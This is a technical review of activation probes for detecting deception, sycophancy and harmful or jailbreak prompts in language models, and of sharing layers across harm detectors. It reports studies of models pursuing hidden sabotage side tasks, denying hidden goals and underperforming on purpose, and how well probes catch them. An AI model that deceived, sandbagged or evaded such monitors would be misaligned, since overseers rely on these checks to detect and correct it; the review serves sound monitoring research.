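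### Poor transfer and a common direction

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, even though some pairs transferred at chance. A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose two tasks share a common component g of length 1, their category components point in opposite directions, and σ is 0.5. For contrast, the tasks in the last row have nothing in common.

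| Relation between the tasks | Own task | Other task | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, opposed components of length 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| g, opposed components of length 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| g, opposed components of length 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| no g, unrelated components of length 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Training a probe on one task doesn't favor g over s_k, since both help on that task's data. In the second row, the opposed component exactly cancels the gain from g on the other task. In the third row, the loss exceeds the gain, and the entry falls below chance. Training on both tasks makes the opposed components cancel and leaves g. Poor transfer between two tasks therefore doesn't rule out a direction that works for both.

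Success after joint training doesn't prove that there is a shared representation either. The joint probe in the last row is just the sum of two separate detectors, yet it reaches 0.84. An activation vector with thousands of dimensions has room for many such sums. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because of their results from steering Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A direction that merely adds up the specific ones might detect falsehoods without affecting what the model writes. Testing only on factual questions, though, favours directions fitted to facts.

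To separate general directions from specific ones, they also trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, one of several honesty benchmarks they included. After removing the directions that all or several domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and performed near chance in the others. The activations therefore contain information about truth at several levels of generality, and which part a probe picks up depends on its training data.

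A stricter test for a common direction is to train a probe on many tasks and leave one out completely. A probe along g would detect the missing task, while a sum of separate detectors would include no detector for it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 28 families of falsehood and 163,016 transcripts. Half of the transcripts are honest, and most of the falsehoods in the other half contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. The test settings were quite different, including agents pursuing a hidden side task, models pressured into changing an answer, and models trained to deny a hidden goal.

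The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of sabotage by agents. For denials of hidden goals, AUROC ranged from 90.4% to 99.7% on five of eight specially trained models, and was 81% and 83% on two others. On the eighth, which was trained to underperform at maths, it was 63%, rising to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without such an example this model doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

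This is the best evidence that broad training carries over to unseen kinds of dishonesty. The strongest probes were nonlinear and read many layers and tokens, so the result isn't evidence for one linear direction. On Kimi K3, an open-weight model, two of these probes reached 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes. The researchers also made the test cases resemble the training data by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the hidden goals, the relative probability the model itself gave to those answers worked about as well as the best probe design, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with the probe's 90.8%.

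Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at 153,000 training examples. Every sample in that experiment drew equally on all 28 families, so the results show that more examples help, but not how many kinds of falsehood a probe needs.

### Two clusters of sycophancy

A probe trained on one dataset of a behaviour can transfer poorly to another dataset of the same behaviour. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy, using Llama 3.2-3B, and repeated the work on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred very well within each cluster but poorly between them. The deception datasets formed no such clusters, and transfer was uneven across pairs of datasets.

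The clusters might reflect two kinds of flattery or where the data came from, since three of the five sycophancy datasets belong to the same benchmark, ELEPHANT. The test sets are also very small, with 22 to 40 sycophancy examples each. For 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a single entry in this matrix is weak evidence unless it is part of a pattern across many entries.

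Mahadik and Skapars then tried to improve transfer by restricting the probes' input. They had the model answer questions in roles such as spin doctor, whistleblower, flatterer and blunt adviser, and averaged the activations for each role. For each behaviour, they used principal component analysis to find three directions along which these averages varied most. Probes given only an activation's position along those three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets, including across the two sycophancy clusters, but sometimes did worse on the datasets they were trained on.

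That trade-off makes sense because a probe with three inputs can't fit most of the peculiarities of its training set. Building one set of directions from both deceptive and sycophantic roles also improved many transfers between the two behaviours. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred badly, so at least some of those probes failed because they used the wrong direction, even though a shared one existed.

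### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Much of the training data for deception probes comes from models told to lie, but operators mostly worry about models that lie unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt supplied a fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but let it choose whether to, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether it had deceived.

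| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| instructed | instructed | 1.000 |
| spontaneous | instructed | 0.999 |
| spontaneous | spontaneous | 0.981 |
| instructed | spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception thus transferred better than the one trained on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. There is a simpler explanation based on the formula at the start of this section. The angle between two tasks is the same whichever one the probe is trained on, so any asymmetry must come from the strength of the target, and instructed deception is more strongly marked. The cosines between the two settings' directions were 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against about 0.011 by chance. With moderate cosines like these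 and a difference in strength, one would expect asymmetric transfer.

The figure of 0.918 also comes from the combination that worked best for instructed probes, which was training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the response.

The instructed probes were much worse at identifying the type of deception. Among spontaneous responses, they correctly classified 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest responses. Some of these errors may come from the thresholds rather than the directions, because instructed lies produce higher scores, and a threshold set on them would be too high for spontaneous lies. AUROC for each type would have shown whether this was the case, but the published figures are accuracies. The experiment covers one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote all the scenarios.

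### Holding out a kind of harmful request

The evidence is thinner for harmful requests, partly because many studies test each probe only on the kind of harm it was trained on. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) covered policy violations in eight domains, from law to social media, as well as hate speech and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). It used 500 training examples for each and tested four small chat or base models and four text encoders. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law, around 0.8 for social media, 0.88 for prompt injection and 0.75 for implicit hate speech.

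The "single direction" in the title is one direction per domain. The researchers trained a separate probe for each domain, reasoning that "safe" and "unsafe" mean different things in different settings, and never tested a probe outside its own domain. Good scores in every domain could therefore come from one shared direction or from a dozen unrelated ones. Their intervention test doesn't settle the question either. They subtracted a probe's direction from unsafe examples and found that the same probe then classified them as safe. This must happen once enough of the direction is removed, regardless of how the model uses it.

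The layer-by-layer results suggest how much vocabulary contributes. With BERT-base, a small text encoder from 2018, AUROC was already 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources at the network's input, before any processing of context. Later layers added nothing for these domains, but they raised the score on implicit hate speech from 0.73 to 0.79. If word choice separates safe from unsafe prompts this well, a probe could transfer between domains just because the same dataset builder used similar wording in both.

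A leave-one-category-out test trains a probe on every kind of harm except one, then tests it on that one. This measures how well the probe would detect a harm for which an operator has no training data. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports harm probes that score near the maximum across 14 held-out categories of BeaverTails, but only 0.78 on the hardest held-out category of XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts match in wording and structure.

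The BeaverTails result probably depends more on the benign prompts than on the harms. Harmful and benign text differ so plainly there that the target's shift is long, and even a rough match in direction gives an AUROC near 1. The XSTest figure is harder to achieve, but XSTest's categories mostly describe ways harmless text can sound dangerous, such as homonyms and figurative language. Holding one out therefore isn't quite the same as holding out a kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons.

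In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out whole types of attack from a collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. When one dataset of harmful requests was left out of training and the others remained, probes correctly classified 71.1% of the held-out harmful requests. When training included jailbreaks, prompt injections and similar attacks but no harmful requests, accuracy fell to 44.6%. Although this accuracy is below 50%, it doesn't imply that the probe's direction is reversed, because the threshold was fixed and some datasets contain only malicious prompts. The drop still shows that training on examples of the same type of attack helps, even when they come from other datasets.

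### Shared meaning or shared style?

Good transfer between two harms could mean that the model represents something common to both, or only that one team collected both sets of prompts in the same way. Fomin's main experiment suggests how large the second effect can be. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A separate classifier, using the model's internal features, correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

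Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin checked whether this explained the whole gap and found that the mixed datasets also had one, of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy. Reweighting the examples, adversarial training and projecting out the directions that identify a dataset all failed to close the gap.

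Wang and colleagues found larger losses. Their probes exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar datasets and lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. A badly placed threshold alone can bring accuracy close to zero on a test set that contains only malicious prompts, so the largest losses may not mean that the probes failed completely. Good transfer can also have causes unrelated to harm. Some of the 55 probes of Shah and colleagues reacted to the same everyday words, so they would transfer well to one another for that reason.

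The probes in the truth experiments may also have learned style rather than truth. Gemini wrote four of the five truth sets, and some of its false claims are true ones with "not" or "never" inserted, a cue that a probe could use across sets. However, the probes also transferred to the ethical set, where the response is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" and either can be true. They also transferred to some of the honesty benchmarks, which other researchers had built from models' own responses. Style alone doesn't easily explain these results, but it may explain part of the failures to transfer, since a sycophantic lie can be just a different letter in a multiple-choice test, which looks very different from a false statement about triangles.

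An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to vary the harm and the data source independently, testing the probe on the same harm from a new source, a new harm from the same source, and a new harm from a new source. Each harm would also need its own matched benign prompts. No one appears to have published such an experiment for probes on harmful requests.

Some evidence for shared meaning comes from changing the model instead of probing it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) builds a transfer matrix by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. The researchers pruned the weights that matter for one category of harmful response, then measured how much less harmful the model's responses became in a category excluded from the search for those weights. Pruning for any single category substantially reduced harmful responses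 in the others. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, but the weights for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those for ordinary trivia questions.

A quirk of punctuation or phrasing could not easily produce that result, because the experiment measured what the model writes, not how a classifier labels a prompt. But these weights produce harmful answers, and the experiment first disabled the model's refusals and supplied the start of each harmful response. A model could use the same weights to write about malware and about violence and still represent the two requests differently when it reads them. A probe for user intent has to work at that reading stage.

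## What does hard parameter sharing gain for a set of harm probes?

If a probe for one harm partly detects another, training the two together might improve both. The usual way to do this in a neural network is hard parameter sharing, in which all tasks use the same hidden layers and each has its own output layer. In *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ruder (2017) traces the method to Rich Caruana's 1993 work.

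If harm probes are linear heads that share only the language model's fixed activations, training them together gives the same result as training them separately. Joint training can help only if the heads also share a trained layer between them and the activations. If that layer is linear, it must also be narrower than the number of harms.

### The joint loss

Let y_ik be 1 if text i contains harm k and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_ik be the score from head k. The joint loss is

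L = Σ_k λ_k (1/N_k) Σ_i m_ik ℓ(y_ik, p_ik), where ℓ(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, the same prediction error that logistic regression minimises. The mask m_ik is 1 if text i has a label for harm k and 0 otherwise, N_k is the number of labels for harm k, and λ_k is the weight the operator gives to that harm.

Training requires masks because many harm datasets cover a single subject. A collection of fraud prompts, for example, usually has no labels for hate speech. Filling in the missing labels with zeros would be correct for most of these prompts, but it would also train the hate-speech head to classify a scam full of ethnic slurs as not hateful. BeaverTails labels each item for all 14 of its categories, so it needs no masks.

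With separate linear heads, p_ik = sigmoid(w_k·x_i + b_k), and the activation x_i never changes. The fraud term of L then contains only the fraud head's own w and b, so the loss splits into K independent problems:

min L = Σ_k λ_k min L_k(w_k, b_k).

The gradient for head k's weights, w_k, is λ_k times the gradient they would receive if the head were trained alone, so fraud labels can't change the weapons head. The 55 probes of Shah and colleagues have this form, and training them together with a summed loss would have given the same solutions. Fraud labels still couldn't change the weapons head if each head were a deep network, as long as the heads shared no parameters.

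In practice, training the heads together still links them weakly, but it doesn't give one head the features that another has learned. Heads in one training run often share a learning rate and a stopping point. Many training programs also limit the length of the overall gradient, so a large error in one head can shrink the step for all of them. If the operator penalises large weights, raising λ_k also weakens that penalty relative to the data.

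### Softmax heads and texts with two harms

A softmax couples the heads even on fixed activations. Each head computes a score z_k = w_k·x + b_k for its category, and the softmax converts the scores to probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Since the probabilities sum to 1, raising one score lowers the other probabilities, and every training label affects every weight vector. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a study of how language models represent beliefs, uses a softmax probe in its experiments because separate sigmoid probes were worse at distinguishing one class from all the others.

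That advantage could matter to an operator who wants to know which harm a text contains. But if every class in the softmax is a harm, every training text contains the common component g, so g doesn't help tell the classes apart. The probe learns to sort harmful texts by type without learning to recognise that a text is harmful. Adding a "none" class for benign texts solves this, because g then separates them from every harm.

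The softmax also assumes that each text contains at most one kind of harm. Suppose a prompt asks for help stealing someone's medical records to defraud an insurer, and the values of z are 4 for fraud, 4 for privacy and 0 for "none". The softmax gives fraud and privacy 0.495 each, so a threshold of 0.5 flags neither. Independent sigmoids give each 0.98. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* estimates a separate risk for each category because a single prompt can trigger several.

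### A narrow shared layer

The simplest trained shared layer is linear and reduces the activation x, which has d entries, to z = Uᵀx, which has r entries. Here U has d rows and r columns, the transpose of the matrix in the earlier formula z = f(Ux + c). Head k has r weights, a_k. Since a_k·(Uᵀx) = (U a_k)·x, each head is still a linear probe on the original activations, with w_k = U a_k, but all K weight vectors must now lie in the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of U. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption about the tasks a model picks up from examples in its prompt, and calls the entries of z "concept coordinates". Ruder describes a 2012 version by Kumar and Daumé in which each a_k must also be sparse, so two tasks share only the columns of U that both use.

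Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers. For 14 harms, the number of categories in BeaverTails, the weights (leaving out the offsets b_k) come to:

| Design | Shared weights | Weights in the heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate probes | 0 | 14 × 4,096 | 57,344 |
| shared layer, r = 4 | 4,096 × 4 | 14 × 4 | 16,440 |
| shared layer, r = 14 | 4,096 × 14 | 14 × 14 | 57,540 |

At r = 4, the shared design has about 3.5 times fewer weights. This ratio is close to K/r when d is large, so it would be about the same for a bigger model.

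At r = 14, the shared layer saves nothing and doesn't constrain the heads. Any 14 weight vectors w_k can be the columns of U, and setting a_k to 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere gives U a_k = w_k. The shared design can therefore reproduce any set of separate probes, so its lowest possible loss is the same as theirs. This holds for any r of 14 or more. Training might still reach a different solution, particularly if it stops early or penalises U and a_k separately.

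At the other extreme, r = 1 makes every w_k a multiple of the same vector. All heads then rank texts in the same order (or in reverse, if a_k is negative) and differ only in how they convert the ranking to a probability. The heads can therefore measure how harmful a text looks but can't identify which harm it contains.

Intermediate values of r can lose category information too. In the earlier example, g has squared length 20 and the category components are orthogonal with squared length 1. With 14 harms, the best four-dimensional approximation to the weight vectors keeps 96.6% of their energy. It keeps g but only three of the 13 directions in which the harms differ. A layer this narrow would suit harms that fall into a few clusters, but it would blur harms that all differ from one another. So a high share of energy in the first few directions, as Shah and colleagues found, is not enough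 to justify a small r if the operator wants to know the category.

Unlike with separate heads, the weights λ_k now affect the solution. The gradient for U is

Σ_k (λ_k/N_k) Σ_i m_ik (p_ik − y_ik) x_i a_kᵀ,

so every harm pulls on the same matrix, and a harm with a large λ_k or a large error pulls harder. These pulls can conflict.

### When a shared layer saves labels

Fitting fewer weights should take fewer labels. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2016) makes this precise by bounding the extra error that comes from learning a shared representation from limited data. One part of the bound covers error in learning the representation, and it shrinks as the total number of examples across all tasks grows. Another part covers error in learning the heads, and it shrinks as the number of examples per task grows. With 100 labels for each of 14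 harms, all 1,400 labels determine U, and the 100 labels for each harm determine the four weights in its a_k. Without sharing, those 100 labels would have to determine all 4,096 weights of a separate probe.

Ruder reports a similar result from Jonathan Baxter, that the risk of overfitting the shared parameters is smaller than the risk of overfitting the heads by a factor on the order of the number of tasks. Sharing saves the most parameters when a harm is added later. If U stays fixed, a fifteenth detector needs only four new weights and an offset.

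Ruder, following Caruana, also describes how sharing can help. A feature may be hard to learn from one task's data and easy to learn from another's, and a shared layer makes it available to both. For instance, U might learn a direction for concealment from plentiful fraud examples, and a weapons detector trained on only a few examples could then use it. Joint training can also average out noise, because accidental patterns in the data differ from task to task.

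This second mechanism may fail for harm probes. If all 14 detectors use the same safe examples, the quirks of that set appear in every task, so joint training won't average them out.

The theory has other conditions that harm detection may not meet. Maurer and colleagues compare the learned layer with the best shared layer of the same kind, so if no four-dimensional layer works for all 14 harms, more data won't produce one. Their bound applies to the average over tasks, so detection of a rare harm can get worse while the average improves. The bound also assumes that test texts come from the same distributions as the training texts. Fomin's probes lost AUROC on new datasets, and a shared layer could have the same problem. Baxter argues that a good representation will suit new tasks if they come from the same environment as the old ones, which is doubtful when attackers invent the new tasks.

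Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear and simple nonlinear networks with one shared module. They found that a shared module that is too large transfers nothing between tasks, which generalizes the r ≥ 14 result. They also found that sharing can hurt when the tasks' inputs vary along different directions. This could easily happen with harm data, since scam emails and weapons questions differ in length, format and vocabulary.

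Ando and Zhang (2005) had already relaxed the strict constraint by giving each task some weights of its own:

w_k = U a_k + v_k.

A penalty keeps v_k small unless the data for task k support a larger one. This suits the g plus s_k picture better than pure hard sharing does, because v_k can hold a category component that doesn't fit in the shared space. They also showed how unlabelled data can help build U, by inventing auxiliary prediction tasks whose answers come from the data itself. This could help an operator who has millions of activations but few harm labels.

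Another form of sharing selects the same few entries of x for every task instead of mixing them through U. Ruder cites Negahban and Wainwright's result that this can do worse than selecting entries separately when the tasks' features overlap little. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) measured this overlap for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. For most pairs of tasks, the sparse probes had less than 15% of their entries in common. The exceptions were pairs among three sets of factual questions, which had more than 30% in common, and these were also the pairs between which probes transferred well. The low figures may understate what the tasks share, because when two entries are highly correlated, training can select either one almost arbitrarily. Still, with measured overlap this low, it is risky to force one small set of entries on many tasks.

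### A worked example of the gain

In the simple picture, it is possible to calculate how many labels make sharing worthwhile. Suppose there are 14 harms, g and each s_k have length 1 and are orthogonal, and prompts scatter by σ = 0.5 in each of d directions. A separate probe takes the mean of n harmful examples and subtracts the benign mean, which for simplicity is known exactly. Its direction then contains a random error of squared length about dσ²/n, and its expected AUROC against benign text is approximately

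Φ( |δ_k|² / (σ√2 · √(|δ_k|² + dσ²/n)) ), with |δ_k|² = 2.

A pooled probe, which is the r = 1 layer with equal head weights, averages the 14 directions and uses the result for every harm. Averaging divides the squared error by 14 but also loses most of each category component.

| Labels per harm | Separate, d = 4,096 | Pooled, d = 4,096 | Separate, d = 100 | Pooled, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
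| 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A pooled probe outperforms separate probes up to about 440 labels per harm when the scatter fills all 4,096 directions, but only up to about 11 when it fills 100.

The 100-direction case is probably closer to real activations, because a small number of dimensions accounted for most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data. The count of 57,344 weights therefore overstates how many labels separate probes need and how much sharing helps. A penalty on large weights reduces the effective number of weights further. Sharing looks most useful for harms that have only a few labels or whose category component is small compared with g.

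An operator can also reduce the dimension of the probes' input without joint training. The three directions that Mahadik and Skapars derived from role-play activations amount to a shared layer with r = 3, fitted before any probe was trained on labels. Joint training should outperform both separate probes and a fixed projection of this sort before anyone claims that it helps.

### One layer and one pooling rule for every harm?

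Sharing U also means choosing which activations it reads. Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the same choice suits three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They selected the layer for each behaviour by cross-validated AUROC, then tested five probes on new data. The probes combined logistic regression or mean differences with different pooling rules.

| Behaviour | Best layer | AUROC at that layer | Best pooling on new data | AUROC on new data |
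|---|---|---|---|---|
| deception | 12 | 1.000 | mean | 0.722 |
| high stakes | 20 | 0.949 | mean | 0.774 |
| sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | last token | 0.879 |

The difference in layers matters less than it seems. For deception, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so using layer 20 would have barely lowered it on the training distribution. It is unknown whether layer 20 would work as well on new data. The layer search used mean-pooled probes for every behaviour, and mean pooling worked poorly for sycophancy, so layer 19 may not be the best choice for a last-token sycophancy probe.

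Pooling made a bigger difference. On high-stakes conversations, the last-token probes scored about 0.69, compared with 0.774 for the best mean-pooled probe. On sycophancy, both mean-pooled probes came last. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the sycophancy data, where the replies follow a template ("I believe the city of Bishkek is in ...") and differ mainly in the last word, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the difference. Mean pooling might do better on a less formulaic sycophancy dataset.

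The probes also read different tokens. The deception and sycophancy probes read only the assistant's reply. Using the same vector for all three behaviours would ignore this difference, even if the same layer suited all three.

The heads can share the layer without sharing the pooling. Kramár and colleagues describe a probe as a transformation of each token's activation, followed by scoring and then aggregation over tokens. An operator could share the transformation, z_t = Uᵀx_t for each token t, and give each head its own attention query over the z_t. With r = 4, this would add only four weights per head. The deception head could then exclude the system prompt from its pooling while the high-stakes head included it.

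Attention pooling is a reasonable default for such heads because it can adapt to the data. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, it came second on new high-stakes conversations and was among the top three on sycophancy. In one sycophantic reply, it put 38% of its weight on the token that echoed the user's answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that the choice of pooling mattered even more for probes that read a model's reasoning to predict later harm. Average AUROC was 92.5% with max pooling, 91.3% with mean pooling and 72.0% with the last token.

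Other detectors learn which tokens to read, or combine several layers:

- *Safe responses matter* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each layer, on the reasoning that only some phrases make a response harmful. Each has an attention gate, and a penalty pushes the gate to concentrate on a few tokens.
- *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, joins the activations of several layers into one long vector. It averages over a window of tokens so that a single odd token can't flag a whole response.
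- Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, first summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layer summaries, so that training chooses both.

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared ways of doing this on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, plain pooling reached an F1 of 73.5%. A simple learned gate reached 80.5%, and multi-head self-attention, in which the tokens also exchange information, reached 84.5%. The order was the same on two larger models. It also held when the probes were trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested on ToxicChat, although the scores fell to 53.3%, 64.8% and 72.9%.

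The simple gate limits how much weight one token can get, which may explain part of this gap. It scores each token as s_t = tanh(w·x_t) and gives it a weight proportional to exp(s_t). Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In a prompt of 200 tokens, one token can get at most 3.6% of the total weight. The sycophancy probe put a weight of 0.38 on a single word, which the simple gate could do only in a very short text.

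These probes are also large enough that saving compute is a good reason to share them, unlike with plain linear probes. The self-attention version has 35 million weights, so it takes roughly 70 million operations per token. Fourteen separate copies would take about 980 million, or 16% of what the 3-billion-parameter model itself uses. One shared copy with 14 linear heads would take little more than 1%. However, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained one probe per dataset, so they did not test whether a single choice of tokens and layers works for several harms.

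### Multi-head detectors in current use

Several recent safety classifiers have more than one output. *SafeAtlas-VL* and *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) train the network that reads the text. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) keeps that network fixed, so of the three, only its classifier is a probe in the strict sense.

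| Design | Encoder | Trained parameters the tasks share | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | fine-tuned, then frozen | the encoder | risk level, harm category, verdicts of three guard models |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | fine-tuned | the encoder and the scoring network | safety, refusal, 14 harm categories, 11 jailbreak strategies |
| Saglam and colleagues | fixed | a six-layer network, apart from its output weights | four combinations of framing and intent |

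SafeAtlas uses Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, trained in two stages. The first stage updates all the weights, training each model to write out a safety level, a harm category and (for requests and responses) the verdicts of the guard models. The second stage freezes the model and trains the heads on the activation of the final token. In the second stage, the risk-level loss has a weight of 1.0, and the category and guard-model losses have weights of 0.2 each.

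Once the encoder is frozen, the heads share no parameters, so by the splitting argument the second stage effectively trains each head separately. The loss weights of 1.0 and 0.2 don't change any head's best solution. The heads can still affect one another's training only if the gradient is clipped across all of them together. Any benefit the tasks gained from one another must therefore have come from the first stage.

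The heads of the 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the three guard models on 81% to 90% of cases, which shows that one vector can support several different safety standards. But the encoder had already learned to write those same verdicts in the first stage, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chat model's activations would support them as well. The category head uses a softmax over 15 harms and "none", so it can't assign two harms to the same image or request.

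GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the names of the harm categories as input along with the text. It produces a vector for each category name, and attention mixes information from the text into that vector. The same small network then converts every vector to a score, so the categories have no heads of their own, and the fraud and weapons scores differ because the names in the input differ. Each harm category has an independent sigmoid, so several can apply at once. Training minimises the sum of the losses for all tasks.

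Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7% on harmful prompts, compared with 89.4% for the best of the guard models they tested, which have 7 to 27 billion parameters. Flagging a prompt when either the safety output or any harm category was positive raised average F1 from 87.0% to 87.7%. F1 rose 4.3 points on one benchmark of plainly dangerous requests but fell 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where borderline prompts produced more false alarms. The average for responses didn't change. These results compare ways of combining the outputs of one trained model. They don't show whether training on harm categories made the safety output better or worse, because there is no comparison with a model trained without them.

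Saglam and colleagues come closest to hard sharing on fixed activations. They took the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak, a dataset of benign and harmful prompts, each framed either directly or adversarially. A six-layer network sorted these into the four resulting classes with 94.1% accuracy in the detailed results (the introduction gives 96.7%). The AUROC for harmful versus benign prompts was 0.981. A softmax is appropriate here because every prompt belongs to exactly one class.

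The hidden layers learn from labels for both framing and intent, and detecting a fictional frame could plausibly help a classifier identify the user's intent. But Saglam and colleagues did not measure this benefit by training a second network on intent alone, and their classes are not kinds of harm.

Khatri and colleagues later reused the six-layer design with two outputs, harmful and harmless. Its last hidden layer has 64 units, so replacing the two outputs with 14 harm heads would need only 896 weights for the heads. Fourteen separate networks of this size, at about 13.9 million parameters each, would have about 195 million parameters in total. The design would be easy to extend to harm categories, and BeaverTails, one of the datasets they used, already has the labels.

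### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare joint and separate training of harm heads on the same fixed activations. The nearest result comes from *Calling the Bluff* (2026), which studies harmful Chinese chat dialogue. Its main system, BRACE, trains an encoder to predict the type and severity of harm together. With a 102-million-parameter RoBERTa encoder, BRACE classified severity with an accuracy of 0.818, while a linear probe on features from the same encoder without harm training reached 0.917. The gap was almost the same with a smaller encoder, where BRACE reached 0.822 and the probe 0.914.

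The paper attributes the drop to competition between the two tasks. This is plausible, but BRACE also fine-tunes the encoder, while the linear probe leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning on severity alone might also have lowered the score, for instance by overfitting. The result is a reason for caution about retraining an encoder around harm types, but it is weak evidence about adding a narrow layer to fixed activations.

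A matched test would take little compute, since the activations need to be extracted only once. It would compare separate probes, a shared layer with r from 1 to 13, and a fixed projection of the same width, all trained on identical labels with the penalty on large weights tuned for each. Varying the number of labels per harm from five to a few thousand would show where any gain ends. Each harm would need its own score on data from new sources, because an average over familiar datasets could hide a rare harm that sharing had made harder to detect.

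## When do harms learned together interfere, and does soft parameter sharing help?

BRACE, the classifier for Chinese chat dialogue that learned the type and severity of harm together, judged severity less accurately than a linear probe. If joint training caused that gap, it is an example of negative transfer, in which a model does worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone. A fair test would compare joint training with training on severity alone, using the same labels and the same amount of tuning, because the effects of poor tuning can be mistaken for interference.

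### Where negative transfer comes from

Harms can interfere when the shared layer is too small, such as a four-dimensional layer for 14 dissimilar harms. Training keeps whatever lowers the total loss most, so some harms lose information that a separate probe would have used. More capacity reduces this problem. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained one network to translate English into French and Chinese, and deepening it from 120 to 187 million parameters improved translation into both. A linear shared layer for probes can't usefully be expanded as much, because it stops constraining the heads once it is as wide as the number of harms.

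Unequal amounts of data can also cause interference. The joint loss in the previous section divides each harm's errors by its number of labels, N_k. Without that division, a harm with 50,000 labels would have 500 times the weight of a harm with 100. But when the two harms have equal weight, each of the 100 texts affects training so much that the probe may memorise them.

Xin and colleagues paired French, which had 41 million training sentences, with Romanian, which had 610,000. Fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. Several specialised training methods ended up close to equal weights and did significantly worse on new text. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how strongly training regularised the low-resource language.

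Dataset size alone may matter less than how training samples from each dataset. *Identifying beneficial task relations for multi-task learning in deep neural networks* (Bingel and Søgaard, 2017) found that differences in dataset size hardly predicted whether joint training would help. However, its experiments drew each training batch from either task with equal probability, so the smaller dataset got about as many training steps as the larger one.

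A different problem arises when datasets disagree about the same text. Suppose instructions for picking a lock are harmful under one policy but not under another, and a single head is trained on both sets of labels. If the head gives such a text, with representation x, a score of p, the gradient for its weights is (p − 1)x under the label "harmful" and px under the label "harmless", and these point in opposite directions for every p between 0 and 1. If both labels are weighted equally, the head settles on p = 0.5, which is wrong under both policies, and a larger shared layer would not change this.

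Giving each policy its own head removes the contradiction. SafeAtlas does this for the verdicts of three guard models. Ferrao and colleagues had difficult prompts relabelled and found that such disagreements are common in borderline cases.

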